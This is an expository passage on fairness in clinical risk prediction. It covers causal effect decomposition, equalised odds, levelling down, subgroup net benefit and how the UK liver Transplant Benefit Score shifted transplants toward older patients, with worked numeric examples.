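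If the model had underestimated risk in younger patients, some gap would have remained. But Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that fits the data badly can also pass the test, and that the method assumes the outcome is free of bias. The spending algorithm would probably have passed, since its scores were calibrated for cost in both groups. A team should therefore examine the label before the case mix.

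*Co-evolution of epidemiology and artificial intelligence* makes a related criticism from epidemiology, that fairness software balances performance measures mechanically within one dataset without accounting for what the data can show about the wider population.

### A clinical reason for each attribute

Liu and colleagues argue from cases like these that each medical project should re-examine the stock list of sensitive variables that fair AI research usually starts with, and give a clinical justification for every attribute on it. Such research usually expects a fair decision to be free of these variables' influence. That may work for hiring, but in medicine, age, sex and ethnicity can all bear on diagnosis and treatment. The team should investigate how each attribute relates to the outcome, including whether it is a cause, and then decide whether the model should use it and whether the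 aim is equal treatment or treatment according to need.

Counterfactual fairness is a popular test that changes one attribute of a patient, such as sex, and requires the prediction to stay the same. One criticism of its use in medicine is that leaving everything else unchanged may create a "phantom" patient who could hardly exist, such as a man with a history of pre-eclampsia.

When an attribute stands in for something measurable, some researchers prefer to use the measurement instead. An American score for donated kidneys used to include race. It predicted more failures for kidneys from Black donors than for those from otherwise identical donors, which reduced the supply of eligible organs. Later research suggested that variants of the APOL1 gene might justify part of the difference. Many Black donors do not carry the high-risk variants, and a genetic test, unlike a racial category, could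 identify those donors.

The weak point in this argument is that it relies on clinicians to judge which differences are legitimate, when clinicians' judgements produced the errors in the records of postpartum depression and schizophrenia. Liu and colleagues accept that claims about genetic differences between ethnic groups are controversial, and that it is hard to tell whether biology explains the whole sex difference in lung cancer. Hoche and colleagues are stricter about gaps in performance. They think every gap deserves ethical scrutiny, even one that favours a disadvantaged group, though not all gaps have equal weight. A reasonable compromise would be to leave a gap alone only when there is evidence for its cause from outside the hospital's own records.

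### Blocking some paths and leaving others

An ordinary constraint treats the whole difference between groups as one quantity. Causal methods split it into paths, so that a team can block the ones it considers unfair and leave the rest. The pipeline by Kashyap and colleagues sorts the variables into four groups:

- **X**, the protected attribute, which is sex or race in their examples.
- **Y**, the outcome, which is a diagnosis.
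- **W**, the clinical record, including diagnoses, drugs and test results. X may affect Y through these variables.
- **Z**, the background variables, including other demographic facts, earlier illnesses and the number of visits a year. Visits stand in for things that the data lack, such as access to care and trust in it.

Call the two groups 0 and 1, and let Y(1, W₀) be the outcome for a patient who belongs to group 1 but has the clinical record they would have had in group 0. The standard definitions are then:

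direct effect = P(Y(1, W₀) = 1) − P(Y(0, W₀) = 1)

indirect effect = P(Y(1, W₀) = 1) − P(Y(1, W₁) = 1)

The direct effect is the effect of changing the group while holding the record fixed, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing the record while holding the group fixed. The spurious effect is the association that arises through the background variables in Z.

Kashyap and colleagues used the records of about 5.3 million patients from an urban academic hospital and 25 million Medicaid patients from 11 states. They chose four diseases with known disparities and predicted which at-risk patients would later be diagnosed. They estimated the effects first in the data and then in a model without fairness measures.

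| Diagnosis | Group 0 and group 1 | Direct effect: data | Direct effect: model | Indirect effect: data | Indirect effect: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Women, men | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.153 |
| Lupus | Women, men | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Type 2 diabetes | White, Black | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| Schizophrenia | White, Black | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

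The direct effect was larger in the model than in the data for all four diseases, by a factor of 24 for heart attacks. That factor is less alarming than it looks, because the effect in the data was indistinguishable from zero. The effect in the data is also measured in diagnoses, while the effect in the model is measured in flags. The models flagged patients at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, which for an uncommon disease usually means flagging many more people than have it. The gap between groups in flags can then exceed the gap in diagnoses even if the model has added no bias. The directions of the indirect effects are also uncertain, because the paper interprets the sign one way for heart attacks and the opposite way for the other three diseases.

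The researchers then tried to shrink the effects they judged most unfair. One method adds a penalty during training, as in the first section, but R is the size of the chosen effect. Another, causally fair resampling, adjusts the model so that the attribute has no influence along the targeted path. They also tried simpler methods, such as dropping the inputs that differed most between groups.

For schizophrenia, careful selection of inputs removed the direct effect with almost no loss of performance (an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.759). For heart attacks, resampling removed the direct effect and lowered the AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.809. The indirect effect was much harder to reduce. Cutting it from 0.153 to 0.027 lowered the AUROC to 0.695. For diabetes, the best model that removed both effects had an AUROC of 0.689, against 0.743 for the most accurate model. Penalties for equalised odds lowered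 performance below a reasonable level.

No method was best in every case, and knowing the cause of a gap does not guarantee that it can be fixed. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) found that fixes matched to a known bias generally worked on synthetic data but had highly variable results in real stroke prediction.

The AUROC figures measure agreement with recorded diagnoses, which may be biased. If doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, a model that does the same will score well, and a fairer model may score lower partly because it avoids that error. Choosing which causal path to block also requires medical judgement. In diabetes, the indirect effect runs through the clinical record, which includes real signs of illness. Blocking it could make the model ignore risk that Black patients actually have.

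### Disagreement about the diagram

All this depends on a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows show which variables affect which. One objection is that nobody can agree on the arrows. Kusner and Loftus concede much of this objection in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Many different diagrams can fit the same data, so the data alone generally can't identify the right one.

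Kashyap and colleagues try to reduce the disagreement with a method that needs each variable to be in the right group but doesn't need the arrows within a group. People can still dispute the grouping. The researchers count visits as background, but if race affects how easily people can get an appointment, visits lie on a path from race to diagnosis. The method would then count an effect of poor access as "spurious". In tests on synthetic data, errors were large once the clinical record had 500 or more variables, so the researchers estimated the effects from a reduced set. Some models that never received sex as an input still showed a direct effect of sex, which by definition they can't have. This is probably because the omitted variables contained information about sex.

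Kusner and Loftus answer the objection by recommending that a team bring in outside evidence and test its assumptions. Experts, including social scientists, can say which arrows are plausible and which influences are missing from the data. Experiments can test some arrows directly. For instance, researchers can show clinicians two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, much as the lupus experiment varied only the patient's sex. Such experiments may understate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

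When something remains unknown, the team can vary its assumption and see whether its decision changes. In the lupus example, the share of men's cases that doctors miss is a guess. If they miss none, 10 men have lupus, and if they miss half, 20 do. Men are a small minority of cases either way, so flagging equal shares of men and women would be wrong. But a better label would help anywhere from zero to 10 men, and the hospital would need to re-examine a sample of male patients to narrow that range.

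Pfohl and colleagues show that an ideal model satisfies equalised odds only under particular causal assumptions, so a team that imposes this condition is taking a position on why the groups differ, even if it draws no causal diagram. Kusner and Loftus recognise cases where no diagram will help. If ethnicity influences nearly every variable in a diagram, they take that as a warning that an algorithmic fix would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

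## Calculating who gains and who loses treatment

Once a team has a working explanation of why its groups differ, it can calculate how a constraint would affect the patients in each group. The calculation requires the distribution of true risk in each group, the treatment threshold and the effect of the treatment. It is worth doing before training a constrained model, because the same constraint can prevent heart attacks in one pair of groups and cause them in another.

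### One threshold and two age groups

Suppose a calibrated score puts each patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke at 2%, 10% or 30%. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is 10% or more, and treatment prevents a quarter of these events. A clinic has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. The numbers in brackets are the events that would happen without treatment.

| Predicted risk | Doctors treat? | Younger patients (events) | Older patients (events) |
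|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 850 (17) | 200 (4) |
| 10% | Yes | 120 (12) | 400 (40) |
| 30% | Yes | 30 (9) | 400 (120) |
| All | | 1,000 (38) | 1,000 (164) |

Doctors treat 150 younger patients, including 21 of the 38 in that group who would have an event, so the sensitivity is 55%. They treat 800 older patients, including 160 of the 164 who would have an event, so the sensitivity is 98%. The false positive rate is 13% in the younger group (129 of the 962 people who would have no event) and 77% in the older group (640 of 836).

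Patients with the same risk get the same treatment, whatever their age, and the risk estimates are correct. Treatment prevents about 5 events in the younger group and 40 in the older. Those four percentages still look terrible, and an auditor could fairly report that the model misses nearly half of the events in younger people and overtreats older people.

Suppose the hospital requires equal opportunity, meaning equal sensitivity. One way to achieve it is to leave treatment of the younger group unchanged and lower the older group's sensitivity to 55%. The older patients still treated would then account for about 91 events instead of 160. Treating the highest-risk patients first does the least harm, and 302 patients at 30% risk would have about 91 events. Doctors would therefore stop treating all 400 older patients at 10% risk and 98 of the 400 at 30%. Without the drug, those 498 people would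 have about 69 events, a quarter of which it would have prevented. The older group would therefore have about 17 more heart attacks and strokes, with no benefit to the younger group.

The other way is to raise the younger group to 98%. Doctors already treat every younger patient at 10% risk or more, so the extra 16 events must come from among patients at 2% risk, about 804 of whom would need treatment. Treating them would prevent about 4 of those events. At that rate, 200 people take a drug for ten years to prevent one event, compared with 40 people at 10% risk and about 13 at 30%. A doctor could give the remaining 46 younger patients at 2% no reason for leaving them untreated.

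Neither change equalises the false positive rates. After the downward change they are 13% in the younger group and 25% in the older. After the upward change they are 95% and 77%, so the younger group now has the higher rate.

Equalised odds requires sensitivity and the false positive rate to match across the two groups. Treating everybody or nobody would achieve that. If the 10% threshold strikes the right balance between benefit and harm, the least bad solution has a sensitivity of 63% and a false positive rate of 29% in both groups. Doctors would treat the 150 younger patients with a risk of 10% or more, plus 153 randomly chosen younger patients with a risk of 2%. They would treat 346 randomly chosen patients out of the 400 older patients with a risk of 30%, and none of the older patients with a risk of 10%.

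| Policy | Younger treated | Older treated | Sensitivity (younger, older) | False positive rate (younger, older) | Events in all 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold for everybody | 150 | 800 | 55%, 98% | 13%, 77% | 157 |
| Equal sensitivity, downward | 150 | 302 | 55%, 55% | 13%, 25% | 174 |
| Equal sensitivity, upward | 954 | 800 | 98%, 98% | 95%, 77% | 153 |
| Equalised odds | 303 | 346 | 63%, 63% | 29%, 29% | 170 |

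### Levelling down

Withdrawing treatment from older people to match the younger group is an example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making a model worse for the better-served group without helping the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit for the general objection that reducing inequality is not desirable if the only way to do it is to lower the better-off to the level of the worse-off.

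Levelling down happens easily because a penalty on the gap doesn't specify which group should move. The optimiser makes whichever change worsens the rest of its objective least. In the example, the drug prevents 0.025 events per person at the 10% risk threshold. If benefit and harm balance there, treating one person does roughly as much harm as 0.025 events. The upward change treats 804 more people, which does as much harm as 20 events and prevents 4, for a net harm equivalent to 16 events. The downward change allows 17 more events but spares 498 people the drug, which avoids harm equivalent to about 12 events, for a net harm of 5. An optimiser that counted benefits and harms correctly, but had to equalise sensitivity, would therefore level down.

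Some of the 17 events are more serious losses than others. Ten occur in older patients at exactly 10% risk, for whom treating and not treating were about equally good options. Most of the net harm falls on the 98 patients at 30% risk who lose a drug they clearly need.

Weak data can produce the same effect. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, warn that if the records contain too little information to predict well for one group, equalised odds limits the model to that level of performance for every other group. A hospital with few useful records on one ethnic group could satisfy the constraint by predicting equally badly for every ethnic group.

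*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests preventing levelling down by combining equality with a minimum benefit for each group, set at what the group would get with no fairness requirement. In the age example, if benefit means prevented events minus the harm of treatment, this minimum rules out every way of equalising sensitivity. Lowering sensitivity to 55% in the older group leaves that group worse off, raising it to 98% in the younger group leaves the younger group worse off, and any compromise hurts at least one of them. A team applying this minimum should therefore not equalise sensitivity by age here.

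Another remedy is a Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, which tries to improve the position of the worst-off group and places no value on closeness between groups in itself. In a theoretical analysis, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds that giving more weight to a Rawlsian rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas an egalitarian rule can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. A Rawlsian rule would therefore protect older patients from losing the drug, but younger patients could still get it needlessly, because a rule that only adds treatment could still add those 804 people.

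### When the score is wrong for one group

Despite the age example, a team should not always ignore gaps in sensitivity. In a second example, ethnic groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with the same true risks as the older patients above: 200 at 2%, 400 at 10% and 400 at 30%. The score is right for group A, but in group B it reports 5% for the patients whose true risk is 10%.

With a threshold of 10%, doctors treat 800 people in group A and 400 in group B. Sensitivity is 98% in A and 73% in B, and the false positive rates are 77% and 33%. This time, patients with the same true risk get different treatment.

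If doctors use a 5% threshold for group B, they treat another 400 people and prevent 10 of the 40 events those people would otherwise have. Nobody in group A loses treatment. Sensitivity and the false positive rate now match in the two groups, so the clinic satisfies equalised odds as well as equal opportunity.

The clinic could get the same result by recalibrating the score for group B from 5% to 10% and keeping one threshold for everybody. Doctors could then tell these patients their actual risk. With a separate threshold, doctors would recommend the drug while quoting a risk of 5%, half the level that justifies treatment.

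The sensitivity gap was 42 percentage points in the age example and 24 in this one, but only the smaller gap needed correcting. Comparing predicted with observed risk within each group distinguishes the two cases. Of the group B patients with a score of 5%, 10% go on to have an event. Neither age group shows such a discrepancy.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated the effect of removing race and ethnicity from their American diabetes model, which would then misjudge risk in some groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have a test that they could expect to leave them worse off overall.

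### The threshold that doctors are really using

A score that misstates risk changes the treatment threshold without anybody deciding to change it. If a score reports half of each patient's true risk, a doctor who treats at a reported 10% is treating at a true risk of 20%, which is the implied threshold. A fairness penalty can also shift the implied threshold, because a model can equalise error rates by distorting its risk estimates.

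American guidelines recommend considering a statin when ten-year risk is above 7.5% and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%. To see what fairness adjustments do at these thresholds, researchers refitted the American risk equations to data on 25,619 people from six long-running heart studies. They divided the participants into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black, then compared an ordinary model with two adjusted ones. The first recalibrated the ordinary model separately for each group. The second penalized unequal error rates between groups at the two thresholds during training. The table gives the true risk that corresponded to each threshold across all participants.

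| Model | True risk at a score of 7.5% | True risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guideline with the penalised model would offer statins to people at about 4% risk and reserve high-intensity treatment for people at about 44% (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%). Even the lower end of that interval is far from 20%. The AUROC, the usual summary of accuracy, did not reveal this problem, since it was 0.822 with the penalty and 0.827 without it. The penalty did reduce the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold, with the standard deviation across the four groups falling from 0.094 to 0.054.

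Recalibration restored the thresholds but made the error rates less equal. At 7.5%, the spread in the share of missed events rose from 0.020 to 0.038. In some cases, recalibration moved the implied threshold further from the target. For Black men at a score of 20%, it went from about 17% to about 27%. The researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibrating all four groups, and few of them had high predicted risks, so the correction may have been fitting noise. Before relying on recalibration, a team with a small group should check whether it helps at the threshold the team uses.

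The American committee chose a threshold of 7.5% because, at that risk, statins prevented more cardiovascular events than they caused new cases of diabetes. The two numbers would have been equal at about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones. The committee considered a heart attack or stroke worse than a diagnosis of diabetes, but did not state how much worse. The 7.5% threshold is therefore an expert consensus, and a team that protects it from distortion is preserving the committee's judgement about side effects.

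### Changing the attribute in real data

Researchers have used hospital records to test how much the choice of attribute matters. The cardiovascular study by Pfohl and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because it changed only which attribute was equalised and kept the patients, outcome and inputs the same. It used data from 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease, 3,388 of whom later had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. The researchers trained one ordinary model and three with adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the patient's group. All four used race, sex and age as inputs.

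In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across groups divided by the mean, at a threshold of 7.5%. The miss rate is the share of patients with an event that the model does not flag.

| Attribute equalised | Event rate across groups | AUROC, all patients | Spread in miss rate | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.773 | – | – |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.5% to 2.7% | 0.742 | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.56 |
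| Sex | 1.2% to 1.7% | 0.743 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.48 → 0.23 |
| Age | 0.6% to 4.0% | 0.694 | 0.35 → 0.04 | 0.93 → 0.52 |

Equalising by age reduced accuracy the most, by a wide margin. The AUROC for all patients fell by 0.079, although within the four age bands it fell by at most 0.037 and in one band barely changed. This is probably because much of the ordinary model's accuracy came from ranking older patients above younger ones, which equalising by age discourages. A drop in overall AUROC can therefore exaggerate the loss of accuracy in comparing people of similar age. The overall drop still matters to a clinic with one threshold for everybody, because it has to compare a man of 75 with a man of 45.

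The result for race comes from one of the six groups, "unknown", which contained 30,300 patients with no recorded race and had an event rate about a third of the other groups' or less. The ordinary model's predictions for people who had events were already fairly similar across the other five groups. Adversarial training mainly brought the unknown group's predictions closer to the rest, although no one had set out to protect this administrative category. In doing so, it made the other groups' predictions less similar. The AUROC fell from 0.785 to 0.740 for Black patients, but rose slightly for Hispanic patients and for the group labelled "other". The spread in false positive rates also widened.

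Pfohl and colleagues also report that calibration improved, but their evidence is weak. They base this on a slightly better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The three constrained models scored between 0.0136 and 0.0138, against 0.0143 for the ordinary one. A model that gave every patient a risk equal to the 1.35% event rate would score about 0.0133, better than all four. The follow-up period was also short, at just under three years on average, so a 7.5% threshold designed for ten-year risk was much stricter than it would be in practice.

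In later experiments, Pfohl and colleagues tested whether such results hold across 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. Nine combinations came from 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, with three outcomes (death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, and readmission within 30 days) and three attributes (ethnicity, sex and age). Four came from an insurer's database of 8.1 million patients, which had two of those outcomes and no record of race. The other twelve came from 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston, with four outcomes and three attributes. For each combination, the researchers tried six penalties: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, each with two ways of measuring the gap.

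In the Stanford readmission models, the strongest equal opportunity penalty made predictions for the age groups almost identical. The total distance between each group's predictions and the overall distribution fell from 0.041 to 0.0010, but the AUROC also fell sharply in every age group. The same readmission models produced the two exceptions in the first section, where the sex penalty widened the gap it was meant to narrow and the demographic parity penalty helped Black patients. The model without a penalty had its lowest AUROC for Black patients, at 0.66, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for the other groups.

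The result depended on the outcome being predicted as well as the attribute. Equal opportunity penalties widened the gaps between groups' overall predictions for all three attributes when the outcome was death in hospital, but narrowed the gaps between age groups when it was readmission. A team therefore can't assume that a finding about age for one outcome holds for another. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs compared with methods that impose the fairness condition as a strict limit. The experiments measure predictions, so a hospital would still have to translate them into patients treated and events prevented, as in the tables above.

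In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) tried to apply equalised odds to individuals. Ordinary counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction whatever the patient's group. That would be a strange requirement for age and heart disease, because a 70-year-old who has a heart attack might well not have had one at 45. The new condition, individual equalised counterfactual odds, requires the same prediction only when the patient's outcome would have been the same in either group.

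This condition compares each patient with a version of the same patient in another group, whose data must be generated. The researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to generate the record and outcome that each patient would have had in another group. They then trained a prediction model with three aims: accuracy for the real patients, accuracy for the generated ones, and similar predictions for each pair whose outcomes agreed. When they predicted deaths in hospital and long stays, they could make the predictions more consistent with some loss of accuracy. However, a model could meet the condition perfectly even if the generated records and outcomes were wrong. The method assumes a causal diagram in which the group and some hidden factors together produce both the record and the outcome, and the researchers accept that hospital data can't confirm it.

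### Counting net benefit for each group

In that counterfactual study, Pfohl and colleagues defended equalised odds as a form of equal benefit, assuming a fixed cost for each kind of error. By 2022 a team led by the same researcher had come to think that it is likely to mislead whenever the outcome is more common in one group than another. Pfohl and colleagues argue in the later work for judging a model by its net benefit in each group. With a treatment threshold t, the standard formula is:

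net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one. A policy of treating nobody scores zero. For the two age groups in the first example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

| Policy | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold for everybody | 6.7 | 88.9 |
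| Equal sensitivity, downward | 6.7 | 67.1 |
| Equal sensitivity, upward | −64.8 | 88.9 |
| Equalised odds | −6.9 | 76.9 |

Equalised odds leaves both groups worse off than the plain threshold does, and younger patients would do better if the clinic had no model. For the ethnic groups in the second example, the formula shows no benefit from correcting the score, because treating people at exactly 10% risk adds nothing to net benefit. Real patients' risks would vary more. If the 400 overlooked people in group B had an average risk of 15%, they would have 60 events, and treating them would add 60 − 340/9, or about 22, to the group's net benefit per 1,000.

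The 2022 experiments also tested less strict alternatives to equalised odds for statin decisions. The researchers trained a separate model for each group, penalised differences between groups in AUROC or prediction loss, and trained models to perform as well as possible for the worst-served group. Once they adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, none of these approaches gave any group more net benefit than an ordinary model trained on everyone. In the models with an equalised odds penalty, the same adjustment made error rates differ between groups about as much as they had without the penalty, or more.

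Equalising net benefit instead would be a mistake, because net benefit is naturally lower in a group where the outcome is rarer (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). The figures of 6.7 and 88.9 differ because younger people have less to gain from a statin, and adjusting the model will not change that.

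Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, deal with this by adding each group's health before treatment. If r is the share of events that treatment prevents, their measure is:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + r × net benefit

A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1. The age example sets r at 0.25 and expresses scores per 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the younger group scores 962 and the older group 836, a gap of 126. Using the plain 10% threshold narrows the gap to about 105, mostly by helping the older group. Equalising sensitivity by lowering it in the group where it is higher widens the gap to about 111, so patients' health becomes less equal even though the model looks more equal.

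Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that refers people to a programme for preventing type 2 diabetes, using the records of 477,558 volunteers in UK Biobank. Before any referrals, white participants scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. With a model that included ethnicity, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, so every group gained and the gap shrank by 48. When the researchers left ethnicity out, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk and their score was 32 lower. For comparison, they calculated the effect of referring a random 5% of participants. This narrowed the gap by 25 but harmed both groups, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that patients benefit. Only 2.1% of the participants were Asian and 1.6% Black, so the results for those groups are less certain than they appear.

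A newer idea is to train models directly for clinical usefulness. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smoothed version of net benefit that a model can be trained to maximise at a chosen threshold. Developers using it would need to be confident in that threshold, since the model would be fitted to it.

### How a calibrated model can still do harm

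Calibration has done well in these comparisons, but a calibrated model can still miss high-risk patients. Suppose the clinic has no blood tests or other useful information about its younger patients, and the model gives all 1,000 of them the group's average risk of 3.8%. If 38 have an event, the model is perfectly calibrated for the group, yet it flags nobody. The 30 people at 30% risk go untreated, and about 5 events happen that treatment would have prevented.

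Something similar occurred in the Stanford readmission data. The ordinary model overestimated Black patients' risk by less than one percentage point on average, but it was much worse at predicting which of them would return to hospital than it was for other groups. An audit of calibration alone would have passed it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach has this gap, because net benefit at the best threshold for a given score does not include the benefit that a better score would have brought. Calibration is also only as good as the recorded outcome, as the algorithm calibrated for spending showed.

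The remedy in these cases is better information about the badly served group, such as more records or a missing test. Calculating error rates by group is still useful because a gap in sensitivity can help a team notice the problem. Investigating the gap is much safer than training a model to close it.

Matos and colleagues reach a similar position after reviewing 63 fairness metrics from 42 articles, only 19 of them designed for healthcare. They advise against equalised odds because it merges two rates into one condition that is hard to interpret. They consider equal calibration desirable in principle but advise using it cautiously, alongside a calibration plot for each group and a measure of how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome. Subgroup net benefit was the only metric they found that measured clinical usefulness, and they think it needs more testing. They favour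 a minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity. This avoids any incentive to make the model worse for one group to match another, but somebody has to decide what the minimum is.

### When there is not enough treatment for everybody

In the calculations so far, treating one person never prevents doctors from treating another. That is realistic for statins, but clinics use many models to ration something scarce, such as scans or specialist appointments. A clinic without enough places can't treat everybody above the best threshold, so the groups compete for places.

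Suppose the clinic in the first example can treat only 150 of its 2,000 patients. It should choose them from the 430 people at 30% risk, and any 150 of those will do equally well. Equal opportunity then affects which of them are treated but not how many events are prevented. The clinic can treat 28 younger and 122 older patients, which gives both groups a sensitivity of about 22% and prevents 11 events. Real scores have fewer ties, but the example shows that a constraint that does serious harm when treatment is unlimited may do very little harm when treatment is scarce.

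The definition of fairness matters more in this setting. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that when one group has a higher base rate, equal opportunity gives that group more of the resource than max-min fairness, which maximises the benefit to whichever group benefits least. If the clinic measures benefit by the number of treated people who would have had an event, max-min fairness gives about 98 places to younger patients and 52 to older ones. Most of those younger patients would be at 10% risk, and the clinic would prevent about 8 events instead of 11.

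When scans or treatments are scarce, favouring a disadvantaged group can also reduce the total benefit very little. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in 480,488 UK Biobank participants, grouped by how deprived their area was. At the usual threshold of 1.5% risk, the model selected 4.8% of people for a scan. The researchers then assumed that the health service could scan only 3%, and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everybody else. They kept only the combinations where no alternative was better both overall and for the most deprived fifth. Among these, the choice of thresholds changed the overall score by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, but changed the score of the most deprived fifth by 4.2. A health service with so few scans could therefore give people in poor areas a lower threshold while reducing the overall score very little.

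## Age and the movement of treatment between young and old

Donor livers are scarce, and some patients die while waiting for one. In March 2018, the UK began using the Transplant Benefit Score to rank most adults on its liver waiting list. A larger share of livers then went to older patients, and death rates on the list became roughly equal across ages. The designers wanted the most benefit from each liver, and nobody had imposed a fairness constraint on age. The shift toward older patients resulted from how the designers measured benefit.

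### A score with a five-year horizon

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. Under the new scheme, most livers from brain-dead donors go to a named patient anywhere in the country. Centres still choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped.

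NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, defines benefit as the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without a transplant. The score counts only the next five years:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

A separate statistical model estimates each term. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the models together use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

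Neither term can exceed 1,826 days, the length of five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 32.5 extra years and the older patient 11.25. But when only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older patient gains 4.25, so the older patient gets the liver.

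Most recipients of any age survive for five years, so the first term is nearly the same for everybody. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the second term, how soon the patient would die without a transplant, which means the score mostly measures urgency even though it was designed to measure benefit.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The reason is understandable, but it means that missing data determined how much a young person's later life would count.

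### Equal severity and unequal scores

In 2024, researchers published a test of how much age affects the Transplant Benefit Score. They used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough for the waiting list, which requires a score of at least 49 on UKELD, the British measure of the severity of liver disease. The researchers added representative synthetic data and calculated the Transplant Benefit Score's predictions for each patient.

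| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Severity (MELD) | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' median score was nearly twice that of the younger patients, although their liver disease was no more severe. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs between the groups by 598 days, compared with 26 days for predicted survival after a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for the waiting list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Neither the American system nor Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, gives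 priority by age.

If the 598-day gap is real, older patients are in much more danger and should probably go first. Some gap is plausible because older people die sooner from many causes, but this one is very large for groups with matching severity scores, and the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. For example, if centres used to find livers quickly for their sickest young patients, few of those patients would have died while waiting. A model fitted to such records would overestimate how long young patients can survive without a transplant.

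The study is limited because it modelled scores for one unit's patients and did not follow actual offers. Its main comparison also leaves out people in their fifties, which makes the difference between younger and older patients larger.

### Who got a liver and who died waiting

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives patients' outcomes by age for each quarter, and the table combines them into years that start on 20 March. The table covers adults who joined the non-emergency list in the last full year before the scheme with published one-year outcomes, in the scheme's first year, and in 2023/24. "Died or too ill" includes people whom doctors took off the list because their condition had worsened.

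| Age | Transplant within a year: 2016/17 | 2018/19 | 2023/24 | Died or too ill within a year: 2016/17 | 2018/19 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–49 | 69% | 64% | 50% | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| 50–59 | 70% | 73% | 61% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| 60 and over | 73% | 83% | 72% | 13% | 9% | 9% |

In 2016/17 the three age groups had nearly the same chance of a transplant, but patients over 60 were more likely to die or become too ill for one. By 2023/24 the death rates were close together, but the chances of a transplant were 22 percentage points apart. A team that wanted the system to be fair by age could defend either year, depending on whether it chose to equalise transplants or deaths. It could not have equalised both, because older patients died faster at the same transplant rate.

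The scheme does not explain the whole fall among younger patients. The share of all adults who received a transplant within a year fell from 71% to 61% over this period, which includes the pandemic. The comparison between 2016/17 and 2018/19 is cleaner and shows the same shift on a smaller scale. The transplant rate fell by 5 percentage points in the youngest group and rose by 10 in the oldest. The median age of people joining the list hardly changed, so an ageing list can't explain the shift.

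The figures also include livers that centres allocate themselves. Some clinicians have used these to help younger patients whom the score ranks low, so the gap might have been wider if the formula had allocated every liver.

### The defence and the review

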